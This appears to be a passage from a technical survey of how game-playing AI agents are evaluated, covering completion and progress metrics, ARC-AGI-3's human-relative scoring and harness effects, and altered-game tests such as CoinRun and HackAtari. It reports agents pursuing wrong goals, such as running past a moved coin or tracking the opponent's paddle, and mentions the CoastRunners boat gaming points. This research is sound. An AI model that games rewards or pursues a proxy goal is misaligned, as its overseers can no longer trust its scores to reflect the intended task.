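Without hints, none of the 22 models finished a game. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout would therefore have tied at zero on completion rate, although GPT-5 passed almost eight times as many checkpoints on average. These were the best results in 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

With hints, some models finish games, and the two measures begin to differ. GPT-4.1 made more progress than Qwen 3 Thinking but finished no games, while Qwen finished one. GPT-5 averaged 70 percent progress by finishing five games and completing an average of 62.5 percent of the checkpoints in the other 20. Readers need both columns because an agent that gets stuck in every game could also average 70 percent.

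Each model attempted each game only once in each setting, so small differences between models mean little. Grok 4's lead of 0.9 points over Claude Opus 4 could easily disappear in a second attempt. When Phan and colleagues raised GPT-5's limit from 500 steps to 800, its progress rose only modestly, from 37.8 to 41.2 percent without hints and from 70.0 to 74.7 percent with them.

### Finishing without full points

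Infocom's games keep score, and earlier researchers often used those scores to compare agents. Phan and colleagues consider the scores a weak substitute for progress, because the designers often used points to reward exploration or encourage replay. In Moonmist and The Witness, a player can complete every checkpoint without earning full points, so an evaluator who reported the share of available points would treat such a game as unfinished.

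The instructions here tell each model that its goal is to finish the game, though they also give the maximum score. A model that finishes Moonmist with some points missing has therefore followed its instructions. Many NetHack agents, by contrast, trained on the score, so a lack of progress in the game may only show that they learned what their reward encouraged.

Choosing checkpoints also requires judgement. The Witness has as many as 30 endings, so whoever writes the list has to decide which ones count as finishing. Each checkpoint also counts equally, whether it takes two commands or an hour of thought. If most of the easy ones come early, an agent can reach 60 percent of the checkpoints with the hardest part of the game still ahead.

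An agent can also complete a checkpoint, then make the game impossible to win, for example by losing something it needs later, and still keep credit for the checkpoint. BALROG similarly credits an agent with the deepest level it reaches, even if the agent dies on arrival.

Evaluators can also use checkpoints in NetHack, because some landmarks appear in every game even though the dungeon's layout changes. Cupiał and colleagues report how often agents reach several of these landmarks. With routines, GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84 percent of games and the Oracle, a character deeper in the dungeon, in 6 percent. With basic commands, it reached level 4 in 3 percent. These rates are easier to understand than a chance of winning based on human players' results. The digging agent would still get credit for every level it passed, unless the evaluator also required it to survive on each level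 for a set number of turns.

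## Comparing goal completion with human players

Without hints, GPT-5 passed 37.8 percent of the checkpoints in Infocom's games, but that figure doesn't show whether a person would pass more. To find out, an evaluator must have people attempt the same goals under the same conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation did this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games it released in March 2026. The foundation scores a model by the levels it completes and by how few actions it needs compared with people.

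### Unfamiliar games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 turn-based puzzle games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game is a series of levels that get harder, and a level ends when the player meets its win condition. A model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the win conditions are, so it has to work them out from the effects of its actions.

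The games award no points, so an agent can't do well by collecting points without finishing anything, as the CoastRunners boat did. A low score is harder to interpret, because an agent gets 0 for a level whether it never worked out the goal or understood the goal but couldn't reach it.

The Foundation tried out each game on about ten members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. They had never seen the game and got one attempt of at most 30 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level.

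### The scoring rule

The Foundation calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). Suppose the agent completes level $l$ in $a$ actions and the human reference for that level is $h$. The paper limits the ratio $h/a$ to 1.15 and then squares it, so the level score is

$$S_l = \left[\min\left(\frac{h}{a},\ 1.15\right)\right]^{2}.$$

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. Only turns that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. The Foundation sets the reference for each level by ranking the people who completed it by their number of actions and taking the "upper median", which is the third-best result if four or five people completed the level.

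The level score squares the ratio of the reference's action count to the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the reference gets 25 percent. The paper squares the ratio because a linear rule, which would give this agent 50 percent, would give too much credit to very inefficient play.

The formula as printed lets a level score reach 1.15², or about 1.32, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115 percent. *VISTA*, which used the official scoring software, gives the rule as $\min(1.15, (h/a)^2)$. That version matches the text and is presumably the one used to calculate the published scores.

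Later levels count for more, because an agent may get through the first by luck. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term is a ceiling equal to the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent cannot make up for an unfinished level by being very efficient on the others. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

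The following example uses an invented agent playing a game with five levels, the number the paper uses in its explanation. The public games have six to ten.

| Level and weight | Human reference | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 1.15 (2.25 before the cap) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
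| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.51 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 50.1 percent. The ceiling of 10/15, or 66.7 percent, doesn't change this score. The formula as printed would give 53.5 percent. The agent completed four of the five levels, using 120 actions compared with a reference total of 100.

To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a completed level earns at least 4 percent. The paper calls the loss from stopping early negligible, which is true for that level but not for the ones after it. Levels come in a fixed order, so a model that would have solved level 2 with a few more actions also loses its chance at levels 3 to 5, which carry 80 percent of the weight.

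### What 100 percent means for people

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a typical person completes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the public games, and players completed the whole game in 145 (42 percent) of them. All ten players completed the game r11l, but only two of twelve completed sp80.

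The average person therefore scores well below 100 percent. Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 actions. The reference is 20. The five who finished score 1.15, 1.15, 1.00, 0.44 and 0.25, an average of 0.80, because slow players lose more than fast ones gain. The average for all ten people, including the five who didn't finish, is 0.40.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but this one is consistent with the completion rates. A forum commenter, momom2, objected that the reference comes only from people who succeeded, and made a rough estimate of 40 to 80 percent from the paper's graphs. The Foundation's previous benchmark had the same problem. According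 to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the human score on the leaderboard should have been about 53 percent instead of 100.

The reference is also based on fewer people as the levels get harder. In sp80, only two players completed the sixth and last level, so the reference there is the slower player's action count. Every model is scored against that one person on a level that carries 29 percent of the game's weight.

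The participants also had little reason to save actions. They received a fee plus $5 for each game they completed in a 90-minute session, which rewarded finishing quickly. According to OpenAI, models don't know that their actions are being counted either, so the comparison seems fair in this respect. But the human figures don't show how few actions people could use if they tried.

### From 0.37 to 99.9 percent

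The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at ARC-AGI-3's launch with 0.37 percent, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players, and a level score could not exceed 1.

On 14 April, the ARC Prize Foundation changed the reference from the second-best player's count to the median and raised the cap to 1.15. It explains that an unlucky early choice could put the second-best player's count out of reach, and that even someone who easily beat the reference on all other levels could not make up for one poor level. In the revised paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50 percent and Gemini has 0.40 percent. GPT 5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.20 percent. An easier rule can't explain a lower score, so something else must have changed as well.

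The Foundation also replaced 15 of the public games with new versions that day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) calculates that the human reference for these games rose by 15.8 percent on average, and warns against comparing scores from before and after that date. An uncapped level score is proportional to the square of the reference, so a reference 15.8 percent higher raises the score by about a third even if the agent plays as before.

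In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for one model.

| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Second-best person as reference |
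| April | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Median person as reference, from here on |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's actions back to the game. It also determines what the model remembers between turns. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

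The Foundation's two scores for Astra reflect a similar difference. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Memory affected the score more than reasoning effort did, since Astra scored 96.7 percent using the adapter with effort set to "none" and 62.7 percent using the Standard harness at maximum effort.

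TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The 7.8 percent figure comes from the standard harness, so the proper comparison is with 62.7 percent.

The Foundation prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same interface. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, one of the Foundation's founders, also accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers, if the settings and cost are reported clearly.

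The adapter seems to match human play more closely, because a person remembers what they were thinking one move ago. With the adapter, Astra is more efficient than the median human finisher on nearly every level. With the Standard harness, it falls short of the reference but probably still beats the average tester. OpenAI's 48 percent figure is for the public games, and the secret games are harder for people too.

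Neither harness was built around particular games. Some harnesses are, and their scores are weak evidence about the model. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0 on another. The Foundation published a harness that gets 100 percent on all the public games by replaying human moves.

### GameWorld and its two human players

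Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, set models 170 tasks in 34 browser games and measure both success and progress. In contrast to ARC-AGI-3, the model knows the rules and its task. Its progress is

$$\text{progress} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{q^{\max} - b}{\tau - b}\right),$$

where $b$ is the task score at the start, $\tau$ the target and $q^{\max}$ the best value the agent reaches. The clip turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. A model has 100 actions for each task, and the game pauses while it thinks. If it dies, the game restarts and it goes on with its remaining actions. An agent that has to collect 20 coins, gets 12, dies and then gets 7 has made 60 percent progress.

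The evaluators read the task score from the game's own variables, such as coordinates, checkpoints or coins. The variable can also be the game's score, and then "progress" is measured in points.

Human players don't enter the formula. Ouyang and colleagues print their results alongside those of the models.

| Player | Success (%) | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the best model | 21.2 | 41.9 |
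| Novice | 55.3 | 64.1 |
| Expert | 77.1 | 82.6 |

The model makes 65 percent as much progress as the novice but completes only 38 percent as many tasks, so the size of the human lead depends on the measure. These results date from April 2026, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

The "novice" and the "expert" are each a single postgraduate student in computer science. The expert had studied the rules and practised the controls. The novice had no prior exposure to the benchmark's games, but some are versions of Tetris, Pac-Man and Minesweeper, whose rules a computer scientist probably knows. Ouyang and colleagues ran four of their set-ups ten times and found that overall progress varied by only about one percentage point. They have no such figure for people, so another novice might have completed 40 percent of the tasks or 70 percent. The table supports the claim that two students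 did much better than the models, but it doesn't establish how well people in general would do.

### Fixed targets instead of people

Some benchmarks compare the agent with a fixed target instead of human players. In *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent plays six kinds of game that keep running while it thinks. Its score is its best progress as a percentage of the game's target, up to 100. The targets are 3,200 pixels in Mario, 85 pieces of food in Snake, 260 lines in Tetris, 25 pipes in Bird, 130,000 points in Temple and 11,000 points in River.

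A score of 100 means that the agent reached the target, not that it won or played as well as a person. In Temple and River, the target is a number of points, so the scale does not measure whether the agent achieved any other goal.

The choice of targets can also change which model ranks first. StartLux 27B averages 16.62 over the six games and Clef 27B averages 16.34, but Clef is much better at Bird. If Bird's target were 20 pipes instead of 25, Clef would lead by about 17.9 to 17.0, provided none of its runs passed 20 pipes.

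A fixed target can look like a human reference. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a formula modelled on RHAE to a set of mazes, but replaces the human action count with 70 percent of the allowed steps. The paper states that this is not a calibrated human baseline, but a reader who sees only the measure's name, RHAE70, could easily take it for one.

### Selected people

Picking the best human players after seeing their results can make people look better than they are. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents and people play new text games several times and try to discover the hidden rules. Li and colleagues conclude that top-performing people reach higher peak scores than the best agent. The top player's peak averages 84.3, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. But the top three people average 79.1 and the top five 75.1, so the human lead depends on one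 person, whom the researchers selected by that same peak score. Averaged over all attempts, Opus 5.5 scores 61.0 and the top player 53.5.

*Witness* (2026), another set of puzzle games, scores each level by the ARC-AGI-3 rule, but its human reference comes from members of its own team. They had no access to the rules of the games, but people who build puzzle games are probably better at them than the public. A score of 50 percent on *Witness* therefore may not be equivalent to 50 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

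### What an action count leaves out

None of the action counts includes thinking time, which can matter a lot. In tests by Pan and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, beats a faster model called Jev in five of the six games when the games pause for it. When the games keep running, GPT-6.1-sol averages 1.51 and Jev averages 13.51. ARC-AGI-3 and GameWorld both wait for the model, so they don't measure whether it could keep up with a person in a game that keeps running.

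They also leave out cost. Astra's run with the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Prior knowledge is harder to count. The Foundation keeps most of its games secret, but companies can still train models on similar puzzles. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and that the model improved far less over its predecessor on *Witness*. Opus 5 may have had more relevant practice than the people at the test centre, though this doesn't show that Anthropic trained for the benchmark.

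### What the caps hide

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. It scored 98.6 percent. An agent that used only 7 percent fewer actions than the reference on every level would score 100, because the square already takes it to the cap. The rule can therefore give the same score to a model slightly better than the median finisher and one that needs half as many actions. For this reason, *VISTA* also reports total actions, and *Witness* reports uncapped scores and a comparison with the best possible solution.

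*SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) avoids a ceiling by measuring how long an agent takes to reach a goal and comparing this with the human world record. In Pokémon Blue, Opus 5 reached the first badge in 160,021 frames and Grok 4.6 in 477,140, against a record of about 40,435. A completion rate would treat the two runs as equal. But as with high-score records, some of these times may depend on glitches, so an agent may get closer to the record while doing less of what the game's makers intended.

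## Changing the game to see what the agent follows

An agent that finishes a level may have been following something other than the goal that led to the same place. An evaluator can check for this by changing the game so that the goal and the other thing are in different places. This test matters most for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent with a wrong goal can still earn full points and make full progress in the game it trained on.

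### How the test works

The evaluator names a cue or goal that the agent might be using in place of the intended one. In Pong, for example, an agent might watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The evaluator then alters the game so that the suspected cue or goal no longer matches the intended one, changes as little else as possible, and runs the agent on the new version without further training. The agent may have been relying on the suspected cue or goal if its play collapses, and probably wasn't if it plays as well as before.

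The altered game should be no harder for people. An agent that does badly on a harder version may have learned the wrong thing or may be unable to cope with the extra difficulty, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They instead use simplified variations, on which people do at least as well as on the original game.

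They report the result as a performance change. If $M$ is a player's average score and $R$ the average score of random play, each measured in the original and the altered game, then

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{alt}} - R_{\text{alt}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}.$$

A change of 0 means the player's lead over random play is the same as before, +100 percent means it has doubled, and −100 percent means it is gone. In one altered version of Pong, DQN's score falls from 19 to −15, while random play scores −20.6 in both versions. DQN's lead shrinks from 39.6 points to 5.6, a change of −86 percent.

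Each altered version of a game needs its own random-play score for comparison, because an alteration can make points easier to get by accident. In a version of Bowling that leaves only the top two pins, an agent called IMPALA scored 62, up from 45 in the ordinary game. Random play averages about 90 in that version, so the agent did worse than random despite its higher score.

The performance change compares a player's scores in the two versions of the game, so it can't show which of two players is better. Ordinary people averaged −15.2 in standard Pong and −12.2 in the altered version, a change of +55 percent. They still lost heavily, and scored only about three points more than DQN did after its collapse. They also had far more room to improve than an agent that was already winning almost every point.

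### Pong: the ball and the paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes how researchers discovered the shortcut in Pong. They had built agents called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances, and picks an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In Pong, the tree based the agent's moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

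This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. The correlation between their heights is above 99 percent, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the paddle's. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle easier to track than the ball.

Most agents have no decision tree to read, so researchers often inspect them with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. For agents trained with DQN and PPO, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But a map shows only where the important information is, not how the agent uses it. An agent that watches both the ball and its opponent could produce the same map as one that uses the opponent to locate the ball.

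The researchers then tested agents trained on ordinary Pong with the opponent made invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary neural networks dropped to the level of random play. This is consistent with the shortcut, but the agents could also have failed because a screen with a missing paddle looks unlike anything they saw in training.

A second version, "lazy enemy", keeps the opponent's paddle visible but freezes it whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The software does this by overwriting the paddle's vertical position with its previous value. The paddle can move again once the agent has returned the ball. This removes only the link between the paddle and the incoming ball. The agent faces the same incoming shots as before, and the opponent may start its next move from a worse position.

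To repair the SCoBots, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects the agents could use. SCoBots trained this way could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent by hitting steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach. An agent can therefore win without seeing the opponent.

Later work found that the form of the input makes a large difference even without such a repair. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on six versions of the Pong screen, including some that blacked out the background or replaced each object with a plain rectangle.

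| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy | Hidden enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale screen | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects on a blank background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Plain rectangles | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Rectangles shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate layer for each type of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| A list of object positions and properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

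All six agents have a perfect score in ordinary Pong, so no measure of points or progress in that game could distinguish them. With the lazy enemy, their scores range from nearly perfect to the worst possible. The researchers' explanation is that image-processing networks favour things that are close together, and the ball touches the agent's own paddle. A list of coordinates has no such closeness built in. This sounds plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Some of the scores are also uncertain, such as the one for plain rectangles with the lazy enemy, where the interval runs from −2 to 20.

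### HackAtari and its human players

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so researchers can't rewrite the rules. HackAtari, software from Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, instead changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. It can recolour objects, stop cars, remove enemies or freeze a paddle, and it offers more than 200 variations.

The researchers took agents trained only on the original versions of 17 games and tested them on 32 variations of those games. The agents were trained with six algorithms: DQN; its relatives C51, MDQN and i-DQN; the general-purpose method PPO; and IMPALA, which can train on many machines at once.

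To check that the variations were no harder than the original games, the researchers also recruited ordinary players online for 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and the variation for 15 minutes. The researchers kept 128 of the 160 people who completed the study in their final data, although another passage in the paper gives the number as 134. Either figure works out to about nine people per game.

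The table shows scores in the original game and the altered one.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
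| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing, red player | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation replaces two banks with police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where their performance fell 37 percent. The Ms. Pac-Man variation is not a simplification by the researchers' own definition. They suggest that the players were tired or had learned routes that didn't fit the new maze.

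The human gains are probably overstated, because everyone played the original game first and had up to half an hour of practice before the variation. Practice is unlikely to explain all of the fivefold rise in Kangaroo scores, but it might explain the three-point gain in Pong. If it does, the study doesn't show that the lazy enemy is any easier. Half the players should have started with the variation. People could also learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents could not. A sample screen from the Freeway test includes a message to the player that all the cars have stopped, and the agents were given no such information.

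Even so, the contrast with the agents is large. IMPALA, the most robust of the six, lost more than half its lead over random play in 10 of the 15 games.

IMPALA's average over the altered games still stayed above the expert human reference. In Breakout, for example, its HNS fell by three quarters, from about 10.5 to 2.6, but remained well above the human reference of 1. The paper suggests that IMPALA's network or training method might explain its robustness, but has no experiment that separates the two.

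The researchers also tested agents that work from objects instead of raw pixels, and these mostly coped with new colours. A PPO agent that saw only plain rectangles kept its score of 96 in Boxing when the player turned red, whereas the ordinary PPO agent fell from 99 to −1. The object-based agents had more trouble when the gameplay changed. With all cars stopped in Freeway, the same kind of rectangle-based agent went from 33 crossings to none. The SCoBots were the most robust, losing less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games.

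### CoinRun: moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to collect a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and touching an obstacle is fatal. A computer generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many as it needs and can't succeed by memorising a few.

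Although the levels vary, the coin is always at the end, so an agent does equally well by aiming for the coin or for the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

The researchers counted failures of competence separately from pursuit of a wrong goal. They counted a failure of competence when an agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end on levels like those it had trained on. They counted a wrong goal when an agent reached the end without the coin on levels where the coin had been moved. An agent that died on one of these altered levels appears in neither count. It would be better to report every outcome on the altered levels: got the coin, reached the end without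 it, died, or got stuck.

An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To measure how often, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how many times an agent would have touched it. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

It takes a baseline to tell whether an agent is pursuing the coin or just running into it. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels, and a simple program that always moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50 percent. With so many levels the difference isn't luck, but it could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against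 the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

On a scale where the simple program scores 0 percent and collecting every coin scores 100 percent, the standard agent scores about 8 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also present their own agent, which got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, or 36 percent on the same scale. It explored some altered levels without reward, formed two guesses about what the reward might be, and asked a person which was right. The method is proprietary, and two of the five researchers work at the company Aligned AI. The agent still misses the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result by describing CoinRun as solved.

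Variety in training helps if it separates the coin from the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, agents ignored it much less often, and adding more such levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within one corner region, and the agent kept using location as a guide unless that region was quite large.

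After such training, a moved coin is no longer new to the agent. A good result shows that the agent has learned to tell the coin from the end of the level, but the evaluator must change something else in the game to find out whether the agent relies on some other cue.

The result of a single change can also have several explanations. The agent that ran past the coin might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so an evaluator who looked only at those predictions would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

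### Confusion by unfamiliar input

An agent's score may drop sharply because the agent can't make sense of the altered screen, rather than because it was following the wrong thing. HackAtari's colour changes are the clearest example. Making the paddle and ball red in Breakout reduced PPO's score from 391 points to 4, although this change doesn't separate the game's goal from any rival goal. When the researchers made the blocks red instead, PPO scored slightly more than in the unaltered game. The agent had evidently learned to recognise the paddle and ball by their brightness or colour. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that the agent was pursuing a different goal.

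In Freeway, two very similar changes gave opposite results. Both used the HackAtari software to stop all the cars, but in different arrangements. In the version that people also played, PPO made 7.6 crossings and MDQN made 0.4. In the other, they made 39 and 40, more than in the ordinary game. IMPALA did better in the first version, with 35 crossings compared with 11 in the second. A researcher who had tried only one of these versions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one agent. The results seem to depend more on exactly where the cars stand than on whether the agent has learned that the chicken should cross.

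Blüml, Tatai and colleagues conclude from the drops in score that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. That is reasonable if "shortcut" includes any habit that fails outside the training game. But the scores alone don't show which cue an agent was using, let alone that it had a wrong goal.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to CoinRun because the agent stays competent. It crosses a dangerous level, avoids the enemies and reaches a particular place, which a confused agent wouldn't do. An evaluator can check for the same competence in other games by recording the agent's actions as well as its score.

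Another way to avoid confusing the agent is to change only the number or arrangement of familiar objects. Langosco and colleagues did this in a maze where the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still moved around the maze skilfully, but it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

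Pong falls somewhere in between, because the lazy enemy looks normal but the agent has rarely seen a still paddle with a ball moving away from it. In a more decisive test, the evaluator would put the opponent's paddle at chosen heights and record where the agent moves its own. An agent that infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle should move its own to match, while one that is merely confused should show no such pattern.

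Retraining agents on the altered game can also rule out the possibility that it is too hard for this kind of agent to play. The object-masking study by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues reports earlier work in which agents trained on the altered versions of Pong did as well as agents trained on the ordinary game. The altered versions are therefore playable, but this doesn't settle whether agents trained on the original game fail at them from confusion or from watching the paddle.

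### Points that disappear with the enemies

Removing enemies also removes the points for hitting them, so an agent's score can fall by much more than its progress, as PQN's did in Kangaroo.

PPO and IMPALA scored no points in HackAtari's version of Kangaroo, which removes the monkeys and coconuts. Having fewer ways to score can't explain this collapse, because people scored five times as many points without the monkeys and coconuts as with them. Seaquest is similar, since the human results show that a player who rescues divers can do very well without enemies. But if the agents had lost only a third of their points, it would have been impossible to tell how much of the loss came from the missing enemies.

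The most direct solution is to measure progress toward the goal in both versions of the game. Emunds and colleagues did this in 2026 by counting platforms and divers as well as points in these two simplified games. If the mother kangaroo still reaches the joey, the agent has achieved the game's goal even if its score is lower.

An evaluator who can measure only the score should choose a change that keeps the same number of points available. Stopping the cars in Freeway does this, since every crossing is still worth one point, and so do the lazy enemy and the moved coin. Where no such change is possible, the evaluator can have a simple program written to pursue the intended goal play both the original game and the changed one. If the program's score falls by as much as the agent's, the loss of available points is enough to explain the agent's lower score.

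### Human scores from the original game

The expert human scores in the HackAtari study come from the original games, because no expert has played the altered ones. So when the researchers report an agent's human-normalized score (HNS) on an altered game, they divide by a human reference from what is in effect a different game.

In one variation of Asterix, the player's character becomes Obelix, and random play scores about nine times as many points as before. Ordinary people scored 15 times as many. IMPALA scored 240,218, which is an HNS of about 29 with the usual references for the original game. If an expert's score also rose 15-fold, the HNS would be only about 1.9. Nobody knows what an expert would score, but most of IMPALA's apparent superiority probably comes from the change in points. The paper's table of expert scores also mistakenly lists 7,127.7 points for Amidar, which is the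 usual reference for Alien, and 1,719.5 for Asterix instead of 8,503.3.

The performance change avoids this problem because it compares each player's score with that player's own earlier score, so it needs no human reference. To compare an agent with humans on the altered game, an evaluator has to test people on that game. HackAtari did this with ordinary players for 15 games. In Pong, DQN's lead over random play was 7.3 times the ordinary players' lead in the original game and 0.67 times their lead with the lazy enemy. Measured against the expert's score from the original game, DQN fell from 1.12 to 0.16. Both comparisons show a collapse, but only the one with ordinary players shows how the agent compares with people on the altered game, and only roughly, because it used about nine people per game.

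## Judging the agent's aim from its behaviour

Researchers were able to expose the agent's wrong goal in CoinRun by moving the coin because they already suspected the problem and could edit the game. An evaluator can also study an agent's behaviour without counting points or milestones, either by calculating how well a candidate goal predicts its actions or by having people or AI models judge recordings of its play.

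### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

If assuming that an agent wants the coin predicts its moves much better than assuming that it moves at random, that is evidence that it is pursuing the coin. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

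For a game in which the agent sees the full state, the definition comes to

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $U$ is the candidate goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a number. The agent's policy is $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the games the agent plays, each with $n$ decisions. At step $t$ the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Random play chooses each of the $|A|$ available actions with probability $1/|A|$.

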